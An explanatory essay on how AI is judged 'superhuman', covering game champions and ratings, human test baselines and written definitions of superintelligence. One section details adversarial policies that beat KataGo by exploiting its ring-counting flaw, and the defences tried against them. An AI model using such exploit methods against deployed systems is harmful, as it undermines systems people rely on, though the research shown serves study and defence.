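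Even so, some people did choose a new test as soon as a computer passed the old one. In July 1997, two months after the match, a *New York Times* article presented the board game Go as a better measure of whether AI was approaching real intelligence. It quoted an astrophysicist who thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but it took 19. Meanwhile, programs that play chess as Deep Blue did are no longer even called AI in some places. European Commission guidance from 2025 gives one as an example of software outside the EU's legal definition of AI.

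A few memorable remarks by famous people show that the AI effect exists and that at least one clear case of it was a reasonable response to evidence, but they can't show how common the effect is.

### Beating the champion without winning the match

In checkers, a machine became world champion three years before Deep Blue's victory, but without beating the best player. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, had lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta wrote a program called Chinook, which earned the right to challenge Tinsley by finishing second to him in the 1990 US championship. The checkers authorities did not want a machine to compete for the world title, so Tinsley gave up his title to play Chinook, and the authorities created a separate championship between human and machine.

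Tinsley won the first match in 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of stomach pains, which turned out to be caused by cancer. The title passed to Chinook, and Tinsley died the following April. Chinook then drew a match with the next-best player, Don Lafferty, and beat him by one game in 1995.

Chinook held the championship from 1994, but its record against Tinsley was two wins, four losses and 39 draws. It may have been the stronger player by then, since it had improved a great deal in two years. Nobody can know, because it was being compared with one man, who could no longer play.

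### Ratings far above any human

A rating avoids relying on one opponent. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, the formula for A's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

If A is rated 2,400 and B 2,800, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)), which is 1/11, or about 0.09. Over 100 games, A should score about nine points, perhaps from two wins and 14 draws. If B were rated 3,200, the exponent would be 800/400, and A should score about one point in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating rises if they did better than the formula predicted and falls if they did worse.

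The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Rating lists for chess programs put the best ones above 3,600. If the two scales were comparable, the gap would imply that Carlsen at his peak would have scored less than two points in 100 games against the best programs.

Programs are far ahead of every human player, but subtracting human ratings from program ratings doesn't show how far, because the rating formula uses only differences between players who have met each other, directly or through common opponents. If someone added 500 points to every program's rating, the predictions for games between programs would stay the same. The people who run the lists have to choose a starting level, and programs now play almost entirely against other programs, often at different speeds from human tournaments. To join the two scales properly, many people would have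 to play many serious games against the programs, and few want to because they would lose nearly all of them.

### Perfect play

The highest standard is to solve the game, which requires no comparison with a human player. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Science* that they had solved checkers. If neither side makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, too many to examine one at a time, so the group started from the end of the game and worked backwards. A player with no moves left loses, so a position in which a player can leave the opponent without a move is a win, and so on. They worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them. They also searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached these solved positions. The project had begun in 1989 and had at times used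 dozens of computers.

They proved the result of checkers from the start of the game and found a way for each side to secure at least a draw. Mathematicians call this a weak solution, since it does not give the right move in every possible position. Chess has vastly more positions, so the same approach would be hopeless.

A perfect player does not necessarily win more often than a very good one. Against Tinsley, who hardly ever made a mistake, a program with the complete solution might have drawn every game. A title could then have gone to whichever player was better at tempting weaker opponents into errors. But nobody can beat the perfect program, however long they study it, while a program that has beaten many champions might still lose.

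### AlphaGo and a claim without a human opponent

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 19 lines in each direction. They try to surround empty space, and they capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, called its liberties. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and counting the stones is a poor way to judge who is winning, so Deep Blue's method did not work well for Go.

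DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks, systems that learn from examples. One network suggested promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search combined the two. The program learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul.

Lee won the fourth game after losing the first three. His unexpected move in the middle of the board led AlphaGo to misjudge its position and then play badly. Lee told reporters that he would not trade the win "for anything else in the world", according to Fortune (2016), and admitted that he had underestimated the program, but also said that it was not perfect. Hardly anyone thought that one loss was a reason to doubt that machines had overtaken people, and the following year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked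 player, 3–0.

In October 2017 DeepMind described a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, and claimed "superhuman performance" for it. The main evidence was that it had won 100 games to nil against the version that defeated Lee. Since that opponent was a program, comparing Zero with people requires assuming that Zero would beat Lee because it beat the program that beat him. It very likely would have, but it does not follow that Zero would beat everyone who loses to Lee.

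### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that broke this chain. They trained it solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The attacker played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's inner workings.

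The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo, which was playing without any search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The next attacker found a more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans. When they let KataGo examine ten million positions, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs.

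*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the study, explains the method. The attacker makes a small group of stones that can just survive inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before it loses the stones.

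KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on the post. In this kind of network, each point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours at each step. A natural way to count a group's liberties is therefore to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This gives the right total for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can go round again, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and a doomed ring looks safe. Wu estimated that big rings that matter appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo's training did little to favour a better method.

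Wu supported this by altering positions to break the ring while leaving the rest of the fight much the same. KataGo then judged them correctly. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation.

People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played on a public Go server without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

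Some readers of the post objected that a computer had really done this, since finding the weakness had taken a long and expensive search. The post's writer replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if someone used one to find a flaw in Carlsen's favourite opening and then won, we would still say that the person beat Carlsen. That describes the result fairly, but preparation is part of the conditions, and Kasparov would have had a better chance in 1997 if he had been able to practise against a copy of Deep Blue.

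### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Later versions almost stopped losing to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: KataGo's own practice positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other, and a vision transformer, a different kind of network that can connect distant parts of the board directly. The transformer might have solved the problem if Wu's explanation were complete. In *ResTNet* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues tried a mixture of the old and new kinds of network.

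| Defence | Against the known attacker | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | Lost 0 of 50 games | Lost 47% (4,096 positions a move) |
| KataGo with more ring practice, May 2024 | Defended well | Lost 56% (65,536 positions a move) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent | Lost 42% (65,536 positions a move) |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% | Lost 78% (65,536 positions a move) |
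| Mixed network | Lost 24% from 24 set openings, against 70% for an ordinary network | Not tested |

The conditions varied, so the table does not rank the defences. But every newly trained attacker won a large share of its games. Most of the new attacks used rings again, with changes in size or shape that a person would hardly notice. One instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The mixed network did well, but its opponent had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt.

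The vision transformer's losses make it less likely that the old kind of network was the whole problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds rings on purpose. The defences still helped. New attacks took more computing power, and one that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at a low search setting won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

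### Superhuman on average and in the worst case

A program's average-case strength is how well it does against the opponents and positions it normally meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does against whoever is best at beating it. For example, a program might play perfectly except in one opening that comes up once in 1,000 games. It would win nearly all its games against people who don't know about the flaw, but might lose every game against someone who does.

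Elo ratings measure the average case and assume that strength is roughly a single quantity. Without further training, the attacker scored 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. By the Elo formula, that score puts the attacker about 576 points below ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers pointed out in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who did this well against the world's number one would rank among the top 250 professionals. Yet the same researcher, a self-described weak amateur, had beaten the attacker.

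A July 2026 match between KataGo and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, gives an idea of KataGo's average-case lead. After losing to a Korean program in 2019, Shin had said that players of his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard, Aju News reported. In the 2026 match, he started each of the three games with two extra stones, worth a lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Even so, most people in the Go world did not expect him to win the match, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

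강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He did not use rings. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and in the third he mostly avoided fights and protected his lead.

Reports differed in how much of this they included. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) mentions the two-stone handicap in its headline and calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap from its headline and calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so years before.

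The best player in the world needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while an amateur who knew its weakness could give it nine stones and win. They played different versions of KataGo, and the later one had practised against rings, but better training can hardly explain why the amateur did so much better than the best player.

When Pelrine beat KataGo, it was superhuman in the average case but not in the worst case. Wang and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" in their title, while the forum post's title rejected it. The average case matters more to someone who uses KataGo to analyse games, because nobody is trying to trick it. A bank that uses a program to detect fraud has more reason to care about the worst case, since criminals will look for whatever the program misses.

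Another forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, places programs like KataGo between ordinary superhuman play and a higher level, such as that of chess programs, at which even people who hunt for weaknesses lose. One reply suggests reporting the highest-ranked person the machine beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For KataGo in early 2023, the first would probably have been the world's top player and the second an amateur. For a modern chess program, probably no one would meet the second condition.

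## Test scores: superhuman as passing a human baseline

Nobody holds a world title for recognising photographs or answering questions about a paragraph, so researchers needed another way to compare machines with people at such tasks. During the 2010s they usually gave some people a test, published the result as the human baseline, and called a machine superhuman if it scored higher.

A human baseline score is more convenient than a human champion, because any laboratory can compare its system with the score without arranging a match. But few people who quoted a baseline knew whose score it was.

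### ImageNet's reference human

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, teams competed each year to write the program that best sorted its pictures into 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and many breeds of dog. Most photographs show more than one thing, so a program could make five guesses and was counted as correct if any matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

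The best program of 2014, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers measured human error too. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 new ones at about one a minute. The annotator got 5.1% of these wrong, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% of them wrong.

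The annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He writes on his personal website that he was jokingly called "the reference human for ImageNet" and had to learn a lot about dog breeds.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got about 12% wrong. GoogLeNet got 5.8% of the same photographs wrong. About half of the annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. So in 2014 the best program was superhuman compared with only one of the two people.

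The two annotators also tended to miss different pictures. Of the 204 photographs that both labelled, they both missed only five, a combined error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The organisers could therefore have given 12%, 5.1% or 2.4% as the human error, and other researchers adopted 5.1%.

Microsoft researchers passed that figure a few months later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error of 4.94% from six neural networks combined, which they believed was the first published result to surpass humans on this test. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on a separate set of photographs, and would probably not have surpassed humans.

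The margin was 0.16 percentage points, or two to three photographs in 1,500. Karpathy's error rate could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower on a different random sample of that size, so the two scores were effectively tied.

Kaiming He and colleagues put "surpassing human-level performance" in their subtitle, but wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. The organisers' analysis of errors supports this. In about 37% of his errors, Karpathy confused similar things, mostly animals such as dogs, monkeys and birds, and in another 24% he overlooked a category. GoogLeNet was better at telling dog breeds apart, but about a fifth of its errors involved something small or thin, such as an ant on a stem, and none of Karpathy's did. If the organisers had chosen fewer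 kinds of dog, the human error rate would have been lower.

### Five people in place of one

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with five people and much more preparation in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). The five practised for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and consulted a dog show judge about the hardest breeds. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs over 28 days. Half came from ImageNet, and half from a newer set that four of the researchers had collected in nearly the same way.

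They also changed the scoring. A photograph labeled "desk" may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, so they listed every correct label for each photograph and accepted any of them, but allowed only one guess.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on the newer photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest human score | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Lowest human score | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest network score | 95.5% | 89.6% |
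| ResNet-50, a widely used older network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

On the ImageNet photographs, the best network scored higher than two of the five people and lower than the other three. On the newer ones, it scored lower than all five. The people's scores hardly changed between the two sets, but every network that Shankar and colleagues tested lost at least five points. A fair part of the networks' skill was specific to ImageNet's photographs and did not carry over even to very similar pictures.

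Shankar and colleagues found that the five people they tested were 3% to 9% more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. By this measure those claims were premature, and networks did not match the best person until 2020.

The five were not typical, since they had all co-written the study. Three had also helped decide which labels counted as correct, though they then didn't look at the pictures for six months. This probably didn't distort the result much, because one of the two who had never seen the ImageNet photographs before got the highest score on them.

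All these scores depend on the answer key. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers most often use to report ImageNet results. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The organisers' 2014 check of 1,500 test photographs had found only five wrong labels, but Volkov and colleagues checked more closely and revised many of the category definitions.

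Errors in an answer key can favor machines over people, because a network trained on labels with the same errors can learn to reproduce them, while a person who answers correctly loses the mark. When Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels, the accuracy of networks trained in the usual way rose by at most 1.2%, while the accuracy of general-purpose models that accept pictures rose by 5% to 6%. This would make sense if the usual networks had been getting credit for reproducing the key's errors.

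### Atari: a games tester or a world record

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, from the picture on the screen. A good score in one game may be 20 points and in another 20,000, so an average of raw scores would mean little. Researchers instead use the human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

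Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the human baseline. A program that plays no better than chance gets 0%, and one that matches the baseline gets 100%. If random play scores 100 points in a game, the human 1,100 and the program 2,100, the program's normalised score is (2,100 − 100) / (1,100 − 100) = 2, or 200%.

DeepMind's human baseline was a professional games tester who had only about two hours to practise each game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's score a beginner's score. They put the human world records for 58 of the games into the formula as if a program had achieved them, and the median result was about 4,400%.

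In the invented game, a record of that size would be 44,100 points. If the record replaces the tester's score as the "human" score in the formula, the same program gets 2,000 / 44,000, or about 4.5%. Similarly, Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, had a median score of about 200% against the tester and 4.2% against the records. It beat the record in only two games.

World records are a harsh comparison because a record is the best game anyone has registered, often after hours of play, whereas researchers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes and reported its average score. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit to test its effect. They also made the console repeat some moves at random, so that the program could not succeed by memorising a fixed sequence. Rainbow's median was then 2.8%, compared with 2.6% under a 30-minute limit, so more time barely helped. They were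 still comparing the program's average over 100 games with a single best game, and a record holder's average would also be well below the record.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline, set by a tester who had practised for two hours, in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. This was a stronger result than a high median, which a program can reach while playing some games very badly. But two papers from 2021 dispute whether beating that baseline is enough to call a program superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* argues that such programs were still "far from the superhuman level" and that researchers should use world records instead, and *GDI* calls superhuman claims based on the old baseline misleading.

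### Reading tests and their answer keys

SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph. In January 2018 programs from Alibaba and Microsoft matched the answer key exactly on 82.4% and 82.7% of the questions, just above the human baseline of 82.3%. *Newsweek* announced that robots could now read better than humans, "putting millions of jobs at risk".

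Declerck and colleagues explain where such baselines came from. SQuAD's makers collected at least three answers to each question from online workers, who were advised to spend about 24 seconds per question. They treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the key. If one worker highlighted "1945" and the others highlighted "in 1945", the human attempt was marked wrong. The baseline therefore partly measured how often people chose exactly the same words. On SQuAD's other measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, people were still ahead in January 2018, by about 91% to 89%.

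SuperGLUE, a harder collection of language tests, came out in 2019 with a human baseline of 89.8. Programs from Google and Microsoft passed that baseline in January 2021, and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3. By the time Declerck and colleagues examined the rankings, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place, and the best programs beat it on six of the ten tasks.

They found that people and programs had mostly not taken the same test. The programs answered every question, but on most tasks people answered a random sample of 100, which for one set of yes-or-no questions was 3% of the total. The human score was also calculated inconsistently. On most tasks it was the majority vote of several people, which is usually more accurate than any one of them, but on one it was the average of individual scores.

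Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the rate for one task is unknown. People got 18.2% of the answers wrong on that task, although each answer was either true or false. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some scores. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, so we can't tell from these figures how much pay mattered.

Details of the instructions were often missing too. In one task, people had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but they were not shown the dictionary's distinctions between meanings. In one question, a senator "received severe criticism" from an opponent, and a politician received "a lot of public criticism". According to the answer key, "criticism" means different things in the two sentences, which few readers would guess.

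Some answer keys were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. For a question about what affects the motion of an object, the key lists "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

Programs could sometimes score well without doing the task. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some did surprisingly well after seeing only the second sentence, because the people who wrote the false second sentences had often used words like "not". Overlap between test questions and training data also raised scores. One program answered 76% of a set of web questions correctly, but less than 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in its training.

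Most of these faults lower the human score or raise the machine's, though majority voting does the opposite. Declerck and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor to show whether people or the programs of 2023 were better readers.

### FrontierMath: one team or eight

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a contest that the research organisation held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to get a human baseline. About forty people took part, either exceptional undergraduates or specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate. They competed in eight teams for a $1,000 prize and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but not use AI tools.

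OpenAI's model o4-mini tried the same problems.

| Comparator | Share of the 23 problems solved | Did o4-mini, at 22%, do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Yes |
| Best team | 26% | No |
| All eight teams, counting a problem if any team solved it | 35% | No |

The differences are small, since o4-mini solved five problems and the best team solved six. Epoch AI thought neither the average nor the combined score was a fair baseline. The average is probably too low, because the harder problems came from four fields and no team had an expert in all of them. The combined score is probably too high, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model one.

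The contest also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full set, 70% compared with 40%. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, and it scored only 19% on the full set, so the adjusted human scores may also be much too high. Epoch AI put the human baseline between 30% and 50%, and predicted that models would clearly pass it by the end of 2025.

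In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4, a set of still harder problems, on which the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to measure further progress. The 2025 contest included no Tier 4 problems, so its human scores are not directly comparable with Astra's. But its problems were easier, and all eight teams together solved only about a third of them.

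### What a sound baseline requires

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between people and AI, and drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. *HumanVQA* found similar gaps in its audit, where 28 of the 49 reports with a human score did not state how many people had taken the test.

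Which people researchers should test depends on the claim. To claim that a machine is better than experts, they need to test experts and give them a reason to try. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and gave them the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Readers need to know how many people tried, because a baseline set this way rises with that number. For claims about people in general, some researchers propose testing a representative sample of adults instead.

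A fair comparison also requires giving people and machines the same questions, answer options and scoring, and suitable working conditions. *HumanVQA* tested how viewing conditions affected 153 people's answers to questions about pictures. They got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who had a brief glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time.

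A human baseline may be too low even when people have unlimited time. One of the tests asks about small details in large pictures, and its makers had reported a human score of about 99%. In *HumanVQA*, the best human score on a sample of its questions was 60.6%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. This was probably because people saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in. A model that scored 80% on these questions would beat the people in this experiment, but not people who could enlarge the picture. *HumanVQA* recommends allowing people to zoom or labelling the score as limited by the display.

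Good reporting lets readers judge such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require AI developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and how the people's test differed from the machine's. Developers with no human baseline would have to explain why. Declerck and colleagues also want researchers to publish every person's answers. Readers could then work out the average score, the best score and the majority vote, and choose the comparison that suits their question.

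All this takes a lot of work. The experiment by Shankar and colleagues took a year, and they tested themselves because it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of pictures. If every test had to meet that standard, many researchers would probably publish no human score, and a rough score with a clear account of how it was obtained is more useful than none.

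### When the machine is far ahead

A natural reply to these criticisms is that a flawed baseline matters little once machines pass it by a wide margin. You can use a bathroom scale that may be off by two kilos to confirm that an adult is heavier than a toddler, though not to find out which of two people of similar weight is heavier.

The reply works well for FrontierMath. In 2025, whether o4-mini was superhuman depended on whether the human baseline was 19%, 35% or 52%, but a model that scores 97.6% on harder problems is ahead of all three. The reply partly works for *HumanVQA* too, since six models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat people under every viewing condition. It doesn't support the 2015 ImageNet claim, because the margin there was 0.16 points.

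The size of a program's lead over a human baseline means little without some idea of how much better the best people are than the people in the baseline. Rainbow's median score on Atari was twice the tester's, but the median world record was 44 times the tester's. This is less of a problem on a test with a maximum score, because nobody can get more than 100%. Near the maximum, though, errors in the answer key limit what the scores can show. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a program that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers, while a person who scores 98% may have answered every question correctly.

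A wide margin over people also doesn't show that a test measures what its name suggests. The program that answered 76% of the web questions could have far outscored any person working without notes and still have failed almost completely on questions it had not seen before. Better human scores would not have revealed this. Researchers discovered it by separating the new questions from the old ones, much as Shankar and colleagues found the networks' weakness by testing them on new photographs.

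## Written definitions of superhuman and superintelligent machines, 1965 to 2026

For one game or one test, a machine can be compared with a champion or a human baseline. Since the 1960s, several researchers have also tried to define, for any task, what would make a machine better than people. Most of their definitions compare the machine with humans, ranging from the median adult to tens of thousands of experts working together, but two influential definitions of intelligence include no human comparison.

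### Better than any person at everything

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin, whereas a calculator surpasses people at only one. In a remark quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination, so an ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people in imagination too.

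Good argued from this definition that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would start an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it. The version on organism.earth omits this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes it. Good thought that somebody would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

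The argument has a gap because the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas teams design computers. A machine could be far better than any single engineer and still design a worse computer than several hundred engineers working together. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, but that is an extra assumption.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used the individual human as the standard. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the best human brains in "practically every field", and counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" is slightly easier to satisfy than Good's "all", since it allows a machine to fall short of humans in a few fields. The definition leaves open what the machine is made of and whether it is conscious.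 Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects. They are also much worse than one person at many things; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. The wording no longer mentions the best brains, so "humans" could mean typical people or the most able ones. The book excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it is clever in only one domain. It also allows for a machine that thinks no better than a person but much faster, as long as it can do everything a human intellect can. A calculator doesn't meet that condition because it is fast only at arithmetic.

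### Results that would earn a person credit

The American computer scientist John Koza set a much easier standard, which he called "human-competitive". He worked on genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate designs, keeps the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Koza (2003), in *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, gave eight criteria, and a result has to meet only one. For example, it can match a previously patented invention, be publishable as new science regardless of what produced it, compete well against people in a regulated contest, or equal something that experts considered an achievement when a person first discovered it.

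Human-competitive results are judged against past human achievements, however old. A program that reinvents a circuit from an expired patent qualifies, although any engineer could look the circuit up. Koza counted 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming by the end of 2003. Of these, 21 infringed or duplicated existing patents, and only two were patentable new inventions.

Koza chose criteria from outside AI because researchers in the field often tested their methods on toy problems that mattered to nobody else. A patent examiner, for example, has no reason to favor an invention because a machine produced it. Koza surely had hard problems in mind, but the criteria are loose. Read literally, the one about past achievements admits a scientific calculator, because it computes logarithms more accurately than the first published tables, from 1614.

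The Humies, an annual prize for human-competitive results, used the same eight criteria from 2004 until 2026. Its page *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* now lists four stricter ones. A result must qualify today as a new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, improve on the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a competition outright. Equalling an old result is no longer enough, which excludes the calculator.

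The computer scientist Martin Monperrus considers judging AI by whether it matches a person mostly obsolete, because AI now does most digital tasks so well that matching a person is a minimum requirement. He proposes asking instead at which tasks a person is "AI-competitive". One of his examples is someone who skims a 40-page report and finds its key point in ten minutes, while an AI system may read every word and cost more. The standard of comparison is then the best available AI, which changes even faster than human performance does.

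### A scale with the calculator at level zero

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper about systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, report that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book. By the 2020s people were using it for so many kinds of system that Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate how well a system performs separately from how general it is. The performance levels, with examples of narrow systems, are:

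| Level | Threshold | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, which checks spelling and grammar |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
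| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | The chess program Stockfish |

A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. In 2023 the chatbots of the day were general systems at level 1.

If the levels measured performance alone, calculator software would belong at level 5, since it beats everyone who does sums without a tool. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Yet Stockfish and a calculator both carry out a procedure faster and more accurately than any person, and they seem to be at opposite ends of the scale only because people call one procedure AI and not the other. The scale has no test for what counts as AI. The European Commission's guidance excludes chess programs that work like Deep Blue from its definition of AI, and applying that rule here would move Deep Blue from level 4 to level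 0.

The words "skilled adults" also affect which level a program reaches. Suppose that 20 adults in a group of 1,000 can translate from Finnish, and that a program translates better than 15 of them. It beats 75% of the skilled adults, so it is Competent. If the other 980 adults, who know no Finnish, were counted too, it would beat 995 out of 1,000, or 99.5%, and would be a Virtuoso. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the thresholds as shares of "people", which could be read as including adults without the skill.

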